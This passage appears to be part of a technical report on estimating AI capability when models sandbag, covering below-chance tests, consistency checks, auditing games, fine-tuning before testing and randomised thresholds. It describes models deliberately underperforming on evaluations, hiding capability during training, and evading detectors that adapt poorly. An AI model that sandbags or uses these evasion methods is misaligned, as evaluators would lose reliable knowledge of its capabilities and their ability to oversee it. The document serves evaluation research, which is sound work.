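*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that an adversary can move the mean as far as they like by changing one value. For normally distributed data, the median's error is at most about

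1/√n + η,

ignoring constants, where n is the number of values and η is the share that the adversary changes. This guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy. It holds even if the adversary knows that the evaluator will use the median and has seen all the data, as long as η is well below one-half. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) explains why one-half is the limit: beyond it, two different true means can produce the same data.

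In a capability evaluation, however, a single model produces all ten scores. If it lowers each of them by 20 points, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean all fall by 20 points. A robust average relies on most scores being uncorrupted, and here all of them are corrupted. Running more tests doesn't help either. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) studies samples that differ in how likely they are to be corrupt, and finds that the best estimator gains essentially nothing from samples whose likelihood of corruption is above a certain level.

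The median could still be useful if the model recognised only a few tests and shaded only on those. An evaluator can't assume this, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often mentioned being evaluated, but a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily shade on it.

### When every error points the same way

A sandbagger can lower its scores but can't raise them above its capability. This biases ordinary averages more than errors in both directions would, since those would partly cancel. In simulations for *Robust Chauvenet Outlier Rejection* (2018), one-sided contamination biased the mean, the median and even the mode. Suppose honest scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model pushes 40% of its scores to the bottom of the scale. The median of all the scores is then the 17th percentile of the honest ones, about 4.8 points below their median.

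An estimator that uses the direction can do better. Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection*, give the example of sensors that measure a pollutant across a city. Local sources can raise a reading above the background level but not lower it, so the background level is the lowest expected reading. With the sign reversed, capability is the highest expected score.

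In Huber's standard model of contamination, bad values can be anything, and the true mean can't be identified once they make up half the data. In the one-sided model, it can be identified if at least one value is clean. Carpentier and colleagues estimate the mean from a quantile on the side that contamination affects least, then correct for that quantile's bias. For sandbagging, the quantile would be near the top of the scores.

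With 10,000 scores, 2,000 of them contaminated, knowing the direction of the contamination reduces the worst-case error by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring constants. If a fixed share of the scores, greater than half, is contaminated, the error still shrinks towards zero, but only in proportion to 1/√(log n), where n is the number of scores. An evaluator with 100 scores would need 100 million to halve the error.

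These results also assume that all the scores measure the same thing and that luck is independent across them. If the model shades on every test, the highest expected score is θ minus the smallest shading, so the method gives only another lower bound.

### Oblivious and adaptive contamination

In robust statistics, the adversary knows the estimator but may or may not see the data before acting. An oblivious adversary decides which samples to corrupt, and how, before anyone draws the data, while an adaptive adversary sees the clean data first. A model that decided in advance to fail every tenth question would be oblivious, whereas one that worked out all its answers, estimated its score and then chose which answers to spoil would be adaptive.

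The two are equally harmful for many problems, including estimating a mean. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that they differ for a closely related problem, testing whether a mean is zero. Each sample is a list of d numbers with normal noise, and the statistician wants to know whether the true mean is zero or at least α away from zero. With clean data, the statistician can average about √d/α² samples and check how far the average is from zero. A single bad sample can defeat this test, even if the statistician first removes the obvious outliers.

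If an adversary corrupts a share ε of the samples, the number that the best test needs is, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

adaptive: max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴)

oblivious: max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²)).

With a million dimensions, α = 0.1 and 1% of the samples corrupted, a test needs about 1,000,000 samples against an adaptive adversary and 215,000 against an oblivious one. The gap may not matter in practice, because the test that needs fewer samples takes far too long to compute. Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that any computationally efficient test needs the larger number against either adversary.

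Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that the gap is limited for every kind of contamination in their framework. The statistician collects far more data than the analysis needs and then analyses a random part of it. An adaptive adversary has seen all the data but doesn't know which part the statistician will use, so seeing it helps little. The larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original one, so an analysis that needs 100 data points would require collecting something like 100 million. The size also depends on how many ways the adversary can change each point. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) describes a problem with infinitely many possible values in which a learner can handle an oblivious adversary but not an adaptive one.

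Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding data from an adversary adds little robustness. But for sandbagging, the share of the data that the model controls matters most. If the model can distort every answer, it can defeat the estimator without seeing the data, for example by lowering every score by 20 points.

### Scoring worse than chance

Some tests for sandbagging don't need an honest majority because they rely on how a test-taker who didn't know the answers would respond. One is the below-chance test that clinicians use on patients who may be feigning. The questions usually have two options, so chance is one-half. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, a review, treats a score significantly below chance as the essential sign of faking.

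On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The chance that it gets 17 or fewer right is 3.8%, and the chance of 18 or fewer is 6.3%. An evaluator who accepts false alarms up to 5% of the time should therefore accuse a model of sandbagging if it gets 17 or fewer right.

| What the model knows and does | Average score | Chance of an accusation |
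|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and guesses | 25 | 3.8% |
| Knows 40 answers, avoids them all and guesses the rest | 15 | 78% |
| Knows 80 answers, avoids them all and guesses the rest | 5 | nearly 100% |
| Knows 80 answers but picks every option at random | 25 | 3.8% |
| Knows 80 answers, gives 20 of them, avoids 60 and guesses the rest | 25 | 0% |

A strong model that answers at random passes 96% of the time, exactly as often as an ignorant one. The model in the last row always passes, because the 20 answers it gives on purpose keep it above the cut-off. The test is still sound in both cases, because its error rate measures only how often it falsely accuses an ignorant model, and that is still 3.8%. But an evaluator who knows that sandbaggers may answer at random can't treat a pass as evidence of ignorance.

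The evaluator also has to put the correct answers in random positions. Any model that can't tell right options from wrong ones then has the same distribution of scores, even if it always picks the same letter. A very low score therefore shows that the model was responding to the content of the options. But a model with false beliefs could score below chance while trying its best, so the evaluator has to rule out misleading questions before calling a low score sandbagging.

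### What happens when people know the test

Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that, in laboratory studies, forced choice tests detect 40–60% of people who fake an impairment and clear about 95% of genuine cases. About 40% of fakers avoid the correct answers. Another 45–50% expect the test to detect this, so they mix right and wrong answers and usually pass.

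Symptom validity testing is much weaker when people have been told about it. In *Symptom Validity Testing for the detection of simulated amnesia*, Verschuere, Meijer and Crombez (2008) asked volunteers to fake memory loss. The test caught 11 of the 19 who had no coaching and none of the 19 who had been coached not to score below chance.

Orthey and colleagues looked for ways to catch the people who mix their answers. They asked 73 students to fake red-green colour blindness and pick the green square from a red and a green one, 100 times. For half the students, they counted how often right answers alternated with wrong ones. People who try to look random alternate about 60% of the time, whereas real guessing gives 50%. A randomly chosen faker looked more suspicious than a simulated guesser 69% of the time on this measure, and only 53% of the time on the number of correct answers. (Chance would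 be 50%.)

For the other students, the colours faded by different amounts from trial to trial. Fading makes no difference to someone who really can't tell the squares apart, but a faker may think it should. The answers of 10 of the 36 fakers (28%) were significantly related to the fading, compared with 5% of simulated guessers.

Both checks are as sound as the below-chance test, because real guessing has a known distribution. Anyone who knows about them and can toss a coin before each answer can evade them just as easily. Most people don't do this, and small language models may not either.

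### Two studies of small language models

In April 2026, the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli published two studies of three such models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. *Below-Chance Blindness* gave each model 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Each model answered every question under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in total. One kind told the models to underperform and act like a much weaker model.

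For each model and subject, the study tested whether accuracy was below the 10% expected by chance. Making 12 comparisons increases the risk of a false alarm, so the study divided its 1% error rate by 12 and counted accuracy as below chance only if it was about 6% or lower. The plan was to continue with the method if at least three of the 12 accuracies were that low, but none were. The lowest was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

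The models failed to score below chance for different reasons. After the instruction to underperform, Qwen and Phi gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama changed at least half of its answers, mainly by choosing options E and F far more often. When the prompt instead asked for the option least likely to be correct, accuracy fell below 10% in seven of the eight results for Qwen and Phi, and to 2.4% in one of those, so these two models could avoid correct answers even though the instruction to underperform didn't make them do it.

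Llama's preference for E and F might have come from the order of the test's options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* checked this by rotating each question's options by one to nine places. It ran another 24,000 trials with the same models and 2,000 questions, with and without the instruction to underperform. Only Llama sandbagged enough to be worth analysing; its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%.

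Llama chose E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after the options were reordered. If it had been choosing particular wrong answers, its choices should have moved with the options. It got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The result for individual questions was less clear. Llama kept the same letter on only 37.3% of them, and the criterion set before data collection was more than half.

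The 72.1% is not a safe lower limit on Llama's ability, because a model that always answered E would get every question whose answer was E right without knowing anything. The overall accuracy of 21.7% is safer evidence. It is more than twice what guessing would give, so Llama was still using some of its knowledge. Llama also chose E less often when E was wrong, about 47% of the time.

The study suggests treating an uneven spread of answer letters as a sign of sandbagging. This test would have caught Llama, but it isn't sound yet, because models also choose some letters more often when they answer honestly, and the test's false positive rate is unknown. In the first study, Phi chose the last option, J, in 18.8% of its honest answers. A more capable model could also spread its answers evenly while sandbagging, and the study warns that the method may work less well on more sophisticated models.

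### Does the model fail like a weak one?

Another approach checks whether the errors are those a weaker model would make. Orthey and colleagues describe a clinical case in which a patient had to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then pick it from two options. The patient scored at chance after the shortest delay and below chance after the longer ones. A five-year-old scored above chance after all three. The patient seems to have expected memory to get worse with time and exaggerated the decline.

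An honest weak model might get 80% of easy questions right, 40% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. A strong model that fails questions at random to get the same average would score about 43% on all three. An evaluator could compare these patterns of scores without predicting how a sandbagger will behave.

To get a stated error rate, the evaluator could run 19 honest models of similar overall ability through the test and accuse the new model only if its pattern of errors is more unusual than all of theirs. If the new model is honest and comes from the same population as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the chance of a false accusation is 1 in 20. This holds even if the model knows the test. But an honest model with a new design or new training data may make unusual errors, and then the 1 in 20 rate is no longer guaranteed.

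A pass is again weak evidence, because a sandbagger may be able to copy the usual pattern. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues had only mediocre success training a model to copy a weaker model's answers, though the red team in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* later did better.

### Asking the same question in different words

In *Same Question, Different Lies*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026) propose C³, a method that asks a model the same question in several ways and looks for inconsistency in its answers. They argue that a model that doesn't know something is confused in the same way each time, whereas a model pretending not to know has to keep deciding how to look weak and won't always decide the same way. In the simplest version, software turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the evaluator averages the distances between these lists.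 This requires no access to the model's internals and no examples of sandbagging.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, the same researchers report that this approach caught 67% of sandbagging with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, about 60% of accusations would be correct if one case in ten involved sandbagging, but only about 12% if one in a hundred did. The paper also describes a lie detector that had a misleadingly better result because it had learned to tell models apart. It caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model.

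The 5% was measured on the honest models in the experiment and isn't guaranteed for others. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tested 16 main models on six benchmarks and found that stable answers are more likely to be correct. An honest weak model that guesses may therefore give different answers to different wordings, and C³ could wrongly flag this as sandbagging. The catch rate isn't guaranteed either, since a model that knows about the check could decide once what to pretend not to know and stick to it. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a different detector, reliable against a fixed sandbagging model, fell close to chance once the model adapted.

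Inconsistent answers are more useful when they show what the model can do. *Playing Dumb*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a set of biosecurity questions, each written in a formal version that looks like part of a test and a casual version that looks like an ordinary user's question. When the author told leading models to sandbag, their accuracy on the two versions differed by more than 50%. A model that knows about this comparison can do badly on both versions, so a small gap is weak evidence that it isn't sandbagging. But if the model does well on the casual questions, its score on them is a sound lower limit on its capability, whatever caused the gap.

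The evaluator still has to allow for luck. Suppose a four-option question counts as known if the model gets any of five wordings right. A model that guesses each time would then get credit for about 76% of the questions. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the wording in advance or scoring all the casual versions together.

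## Does training the model before the test remove its room to manipulate?

All the tests and bounds so far leave the model unchanged. An evaluator with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model, training it briefly on correct solutions to tasks like those in the test, before recording its score. This training narrows the range of scores that the model or its developer can produce. The formula that turns scores into estimates can stay the same.

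When a model can hide up to c points, no formula can get the worst-case error below c/2. Training the model before the test can lower that limit if it reduces c. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning on correct examples the most widely adopted way to bring out hidden capability.

### Five models, with and without training

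The best comparison of auditing with and without training comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published in December 2025. In the main game, a blue team of three or four people had to say which of a red team's five models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

Two of the five models were sandbaggers. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were honest, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of an argument. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 points higher on some task when the prompt contained its password. An honest model could not score more than 5 points below the model it came from.

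To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%. It also had to back every accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct solutions per test, written by a stronger model. The blue team received no feedback on its performance between the two phases.

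| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% | wrong |
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% | right |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% | right |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% | wrong |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% | wrong |

Without training, the blue team classified one model of five correctly, and the only model it was willing to see deployed was Cedar. With training it got two right, when tossing a coin would have got 2.5 on average. (The researchers suspect that the blue team exaggerated its probabilities to improve its chances of winning, so the two figures of 49%, just under the limit, probably mean little.)

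The training worked much better than the verdicts suggest. The blue team picked a single correct solution for a task, trained the model on it repeatedly, and kept the best-scoring version. This raised Cedar's scores so much, on so many tasks, that the blue team became almost certain Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking, so the team stopped suspecting it. After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on one correct hacking solution would have raised its score by about 35 points. So a single demonstration of the right task was enough to restore full performance in both sandbaggers.

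With more time, the blue team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew, which it never trained. That would have made four out of five. But picking the right experiment is much easier when you already know the answer.

### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and a small model that the blue team knew to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Most models got close to 100% at tic-tac-toe after training on one game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

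Let g be the number of points that a model gains because the training taught it something, and suppose the training removes all of the shading, s. The score before training is x = θ − s, as always. The score after it is

x′ = θ + g,

so the improvement is x′ − x = s + g.

To detect sandbagging, an evaluator has to work out s from s + g, which is again one equation with two unknowns. A 10-point improvement could come from a model that was hiding 10 points and learned nothing, or from an honest model that learned 10. An evaluator who only wants to know θ can ignore s, because it has dropped out of x′. They still need g, but they can estimate it by training models known to be honest, whereas s depends on what the model is trying to achieve. They can also train every model, which wastes a little computing time on the honest ones but avoids having to accuse any model of sandbagging.

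Oak shows how large g can be. Its password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35, so about 22 points of the training gain weren't hidden ability. Presumably the demonstration taught Oak something about doing these challenges. An evaluator who attributed the whole improvement to sandbagging would have overstated the sandbagging by about 22 points, and one who treated the trained score as Oak's capability would have overestimated that capability by the same amount.

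This changes what a sensible correction looks like. Suppose training can teach a model anything from 0 to G points and leave anything from 0 to c′ points hidden. The capability is then between x′ − G and x′ + c′. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is

x′ + (c′ − G)/2,

and it can be off by up to (c′ + G)/2. The first row of the table is the earlier example, without training.

| Most the model can still hide, c′ | Most the training can teach, G | Correction to the trained score | Worst-case error |
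|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (no training) | 0 | +15 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| 0 | 22 | −11 | 11 |

After training, the evaluator may need to lower the capability estimate to account for what the training taught the model. If training can teach as much as it seems to have taught Oak, most of the benefit of training before the test disappears, even when no sandbagging is left. This is a reason to train on as few examples as are needed to remove sandbagging. The blue team used single demonstrations for this reason, expecting them to help honest models less.

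Whether g is an error depends on whether users can train the model. If anyone can download the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so the concern is what it can do after a little training. The trained score is a direct lower limit on that ability. If users can only reach the model through a company's servers and can't train it, the evaluator should try to subtract g.

### Would it work on a model that was trying?

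The researchers' most important caveat is that trained-in underperformance may be easier to undo than strategic underperformance. Earlier training had taught the sandbaggers in the game to do badly under certain conditions, and a little more training could remove the habit. They probably had no reasons for doing badly and may have been barely aware of it. A model that underperforms to protect some goal might decide afresh in each situation whether to hold back. It might also recognise that it is being trained to stop underperforming, do well during the training so that there is nothing to correct, and underperform again on the test, though nobody knows how well this would work.

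The game doesn't test whether training works against a red team that expects it, either. The organisers decided to allow training after seeing the results of the first phase, and the models stayed the same, so the red team had no opportunity to respond. The models were at best a good response to an evaluator who couldn't train them. The result is useful because it shows that training works against sandbagging that wasn't designed to withstand it, but it doesn't guarantee that training will still work once the method is published.

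The two games, including a practice round, also used only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate an error rate for any method. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model, and all the tasks had clear right answers.

Later work covers more models but has the same basic weakness. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) fine-tuned eleven password-locked models, the largest about twenty times the size of the smallest. Fine-tuning restored between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. But it restored at most 19% in a model organism that researchers had designed to resist elicitation, even though the password still brought out the hidden ability. So even after training, an evaluator can't assume that c′ is zero.

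Le and colleagues also tried adjusting a few of the model's internal signals to the values they take when it answers honestly. On the eleven models, this worked about as well as fine-tuning. Because it left the weights unchanged, it taught the models nothing, so it might avoid the problem with g. But it needs a few examples of the same model behaving honestly. An adjustment fitted to models prompted to sandbag didn't work on models that had learned to sandbag in training, and an evaluator facing a real sandbagger wouldn't know which kind it was.

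### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning needs correct answers. In 2024, Tice and colleagues suggested a method that doesn't need them for training, which is to add random noise to the model's weights and see whether its score goes up. Noise should make a model that isn't sandbagging worse. But if a sandbagging model's underperformance depends on some delicate mechanism, noise might break that mechanism before it damages the underlying ability, and the score would rise, as it often did in their experiments.

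The method has performed poorly in later tests. After the auditing game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested a version of it on Cedar and Oak, dividing the best score at any noise level by the score with no noise. Luck alone can push this ratio above 1, since it uses the best of many results. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to be much use. By comparison, noise had typically doubled the scores of models that had only been prompted to sandbag. Le and colleagues also tried noise on their eleven password-locked models and recovered between 0% and 3% of the hidden performance.

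An unexplained improvement under noise is still worth investigating. The absence of one is no evidence of honesty.

### When developers inflate scores

A developer who wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark can train the model on questions like those in the test. Keeping the real questions private doesn't prevent this, since similar ones are easy to write.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat this as a Stackelberg game. The designer of a leaderboard moves first and announces an amount of training, Δ, that every submitted model will get on the benchmark's type of task before the test. This is called tune-before-test, and an ordinary benchmark is the case where Δ = 0. The developers see Δ and then all choose at once how much extra training of this type, e, to do themselves. A model of latent quality θ scores v(θ, Δ + e), and its developer gets

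R(rank) − c(e),

which is the reward for the model's place on the leaderboard minus the cost of the extra training. The developers know how good one another's models are. The designer doesn't, and wants a ranking that matches θ.

Chen and colleagues show that any Nash equilibrium in which developers don't randomise ranks the models correctly and involves no extra training. The last-place developer gets the last-place reward anyway, so it has no reason to do extra training. The developer one place up then has no challenger and doesn't need extra training either, and the same argument applies to every developer above.

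So the only candidate is the situation in which nobody does any extra training, and it is an equilibrium if no developer wants to overtake the model just above. For a model in place r, this means

c(eᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ,

where eᵣ is the extra training it needs to overtake. If overtaking is worth the cost for even one model, there is no equilibrium of this kind.

Suppose that model A is better than model B by the equivalent of 20 steps of training, and that each developer would do up to 100 steps to finish first instead of second. If neither trains, B's developer can take the lead with 21 steps. A's developer then does just enough training to win it back, and the two keep responding to each other until B's developer would need more than 100 steps to take first place. B's developer then gives up and does no training. A's developer no longer needs to train either, so B's developer can again win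 with 21 steps. Whatever amounts of training the two choose, at least one of them would do better by changing its own.

Chen and colleagues think many real benchmarks are like this, because the leading models often have very similar scores and a little training can change their order. If so, these leaderboards never settle, and a visitor can't tell which stage of the race the current ranking reflects. The theorem leaves open whether there is an equilibrium in which developers randomise.

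### Why tuning every model can help

Training on a benchmark has diminishing returns. If the designer has already given every model a good deal of it, a developer needs much more to gain another point, and overtaking may no longer be worth the cost. The argument rests on these assumptions:

- Each extra step of training costs a developer at least as much as the last, and the total cost has no limit.
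- With the same amount of training, a better model gets a higher score.
- More training never lowers the score, but its returns diminish and the score eventually levels off.
- The higher the target score, the more extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one, or at least it never needs less.
- Ties don't go to the weaker model.

These guarantee that tuning never makes overtaking easier, but not that it makes overtaking harder. If A's advantage over B were always worth exactly 20 steps, B would still need 21 steps to overtake after any amount of tuning, and the race would continue. Tuning produces an equilibrium only if the gap grows enough, for example because better models learn faster or level off at higher scores.

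In the case study by Chen and colleagues, tuning the models before the test greatly increased the extra training needed to change their ranking. The study took five models from the Qwen2.5 family and used their size as a stand-in for latent quality. Each model was trained for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, on Winogrande, a test of using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Chen and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's progress and calculated how much extra training would be enough to change the ranking. That amount rose from 18 steps without tuning to at least 384,668 after 3,000 steps of tuning.

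The second figure is an extrapolation to about 128 times the length of the longest run, so it shouldn't be taken literally. Much less tuning may be enough. If one place on the leaderboard is worth 1,000 steps of training, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps of tuning would stop the race between the pair of models hardest to stabilise.

The five models also differ in size by a factor of 28, while rivals at the top of a leaderboard may be almost equally good. The assumptions mostly held on the eight other benchmarks. On one, the smaller models couldn't catch up with the larger ones at all, so developers had no reason to try and tuning had nothing to fix. The analysis also leaves out noise in the scores and uncertainty about competitors. Noise could matter a lot when two models are close, because a developer might then gain from extra training that only improves the odds of coming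 out ahead.

There is separate evidence that tuning makes rankings more consistent. Zhang and colleagues found earlier that models whose rankings changed from one benchmark to another ranked much more consistently once each had trained on the relevant task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar consistency with a variant of tuning that needs no training data.

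### One procedure for both kinds of manipulation

An evaluator who trains the model doesn't have to guess whether its score is too low or too high. Suppose that preparing for a test raises any model's score by 10 points the first time and has no effect after that, and that training also removes all sandbagging.

| Model | Capability | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
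| Honest and unprepared | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Prepared by its developer | 65 | 75 | 75 |
| Sandbagging | 70 | 40 | 80 |

Before training, the least capable model ranks first. After training, the models are ranked correctly, but every score is 10 points too high. An evaluator who knew g could correct this error.

In theory, the case for tuning before the test is stronger against inflated scores than against sandbagging. The ranking result assumes that developers know exactly what the designer will do, so publishing the procedure doesn't weaken it. Nobody has shown anything comparable for a model that knows it is about to be trained. Inflating a score further takes more and more computing power, and tuning increases the amount needed. Hiding ability may take no extra resources, so tuning may not deter it in the same way.

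Ranking models on a leaderboard only requires getting their order right, but applying a safety threshold requires the evaluator to know g reasonably well. If the threshold is 75, misjudging what training taught by 10 points would change the verdict on the honest model in the table.

### Tasks without an answer key

Training a model on correct solutions requires a source for them. In the auditing game, a stronger model supplied them. Evaluators of the most capable models won't have a stronger one to use and may need human experts. For open-ended work such as scientific research, there may be no correct solution to train on. Even where one exists, training a reasoning model on another model's solution could disrupt its own way of reasoning and make it perform worse.

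Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, needs only a way to score them. But it can reward only what the model does, so it has little to reinforce if the model consistently avoids good answers. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some model organisms that resisted reinforcement learning recovered quickly when trained on correct demonstrations, while noise gave only a temporary gain.

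If nobody can mark the work reliably either, the evaluator has to train on other tasks and hope that the effect carries over. It did for Cedar, whose score rose by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points at tic-tac-toe after training on one science question. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and training it on other tasks made almost no difference to its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either. A model trying to avoid restrictions would have most reason to hold back only on dangerous tasks, as Oak did, and evaluators will have no good solutions to train on for some of those tasks.

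## Should the evaluator randomise?

An evaluator who has no correct solutions to train on can still try to be less predictable. If a model, or its developer, doesn't know exactly what is coming, it is harder for either of them to prepare for it. The evaluator could leave any of these to chance:

- the formula, for example by tossing a coin between two corrections
- the threshold above which a model faces restrictions
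- the tasks in the test
- the occasions of testing, so that any piece of ordinary work might turn out to be a test.

The model may know the odds in each case, just not the result of the draw.

### Tossing a coin between formulas

Suppose a model scores 40 and may have hidden up to 30 points, and the evaluator tosses a coin to choose between estimates of 40 and 70. If the capability is 40, the squared error is either 0 or 900, which averages 450. Always reporting the midpoint, 55, would give a squared error of 225. The figures are the same if the capability is 70.

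This is true of every randomised formula. Let T be the random estimate that the evaluator gives for some score, and let T̄ be its average over the evaluator's own draw. For any capability θ,

E[(T − θ)²] = (T̄ − θ)² + Var(T).

A variance can't be negative, so always reporting T̄ is at least as good as drawing T at random, and it is strictly better if the draw makes any difference to the estimate. The same holds for any penalty L that is convex, meaning that each extra point of error does at least as much harm as the last. Jensen's inequality says that

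L(T̄ − θ) ≤ E[L(T − θ)].

The inequality holds for each score separately, so it holds for any fixed behaviour of the model, including the most damaging. Randomising the formula therefore can't improve a worst-case guarantee such as c/2.

Randomising the formula won't change a model's behaviour if its objective depends only on the average estimate, though it might otherwise. In Frankel and Kartik's framework, a model shades its score exactly as much when the evaluator draws the score's weight at random from 0.4 and 0.8 as when the evaluator always uses 0.6, but the random weight leads to larger errors.

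### Thresholds

Randomising can help with pass-or-fail decisions. Suppose the evaluator wants to restrict models with a capability above 60, and a model that scores 40 has a capability of either 40 or 70. Restricting it is a mistake if its capability is 40, and clearing it is a mistake if its capability is 70. A coin toss is wrong half the time in either case, so it cuts the worst-case chance of a mistake from 100% to 50%. Jensen's inequality lets the evaluator replace a random estimate with its average when the penalty is convex, but that doesn't work here because there is no decision halfway between restricting a model and clearing it. When the penalty isn't convex, the algorithm in *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* produces only a randomised estimator, and finding the best non-random one can be computationally intractable.

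This benefit exists only in the worst case. An evaluator who thinks one of the two capabilities is more likely will make fewer mistakes on average by acting on that belief.

Randomising the threshold can also change what the model does. Suppose a model has a capability of 80 and the evaluator takes scores at face value. If the model knows that the threshold is 70, it can avoid restrictions by hiding 10 points. If the evaluator will draw the threshold uniformly between 60 and 80, each hidden point lowers the risk of restrictions by 5 percentage points, and the model has to hide 20 points to eliminate it. The table assumes that every hidden point carries the same penalty, expressed as a share of the harm that restrictions would do to the model.

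| Penalty per hidden point | Shading if the threshold is 70 | Shading if the threshold is random |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 20 |
| 7% | 10 | 0 |
| 12% | 0 | 0 |

A random threshold makes the model honest when the penalty for hiding is moderate, but doubles the shading when the penalty is close to zero. It also causes mistakes, such as an honest model with a capability of 65, which would face restrictions a quarter of the time even though 65 is below 70.

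### Lotteries that make hiding less attractive

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example in which a randomised rule beats every fixed rule. The example is about applicants who want to be accepted, but it also works for sandbagging. In the sandbagging version, half the models are strong and half are weak, and the evaluator wants to restrict only the strong ones. A strong model can pass for a weak one, but doing so lowers its payoff by half as much as the restrictions would.

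Any fixed rule then gets at most half of the decisions right. If the evaluator restricts high scorers and clears low scorers, the strong models hide their capability and the evaluator clears everyone, which is right half the time. Restricting every model is also right half the time. The evaluator can do better by clearing all the low scorers and a random half of the high scorers. Hiding would then raise a strong model's chance of clearance from 50% to 100%, but the model would lose exactly as much as it gained, so it has no reason to hide. The evaluator is right about every weak model and half of the strong ones, or 75% overall.

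If hiding its capability lowers a model's payoff by a fraction q of the amount that restrictions would, the best lottery restricts a fraction q of the high scorers and gets (1 + q)/2 of the decisions right. When hiding doesn't lower the payoff, q is zero and the lottery is no better than a fixed rule.

The evaluator also needs to commit to the lottery in advance, because once the strong models have answered honestly, it would rather restrict all the high scorers. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a class of such problems, a randomised rule can't beat the best fixed rule without this commitment. They suggest that collecting only noisy information might be an easier commitment to keep, since an institution can't use a precise score it never collected. They also point out that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes. A developer whose model was restricted by lottery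 would probably object on the same grounds.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study pass-or-fail tests that candidates can falsify at a cost. They find that the best tests set a stricter standard than the evaluator needs, but give candidates who fall short some chance of approval so that they have less reason to cheat.

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) note that the best randomised rule can never be worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is a randomised rule with only one possible outcome. They argue that the best randomised rule is strictly better if the best fixed rules still make mistakes and two of them cannot both be gamed by the same behaviour. Their proof assumes that an agent's best response to a rule is the one that causes the most mistakes. This assumption fits a zero-sum game better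 than it fits a model that acts only to avoid restrictions.

Revealing the result of the draw is sometimes better than hiding it. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), an adversary chooses each of a long series of agents before the learner draws its rule, and the learner can do better by showing each agent the rule before the agent responds. According to *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), revealing the draw allows the learner's mistake rate to approach that of the best fixed rule, while hiding it may leave a constant gap between the two rates. Randomness protects this learner from the adversary, and it can still do that after the agents have seen the result.

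### Drawing the tasks at random

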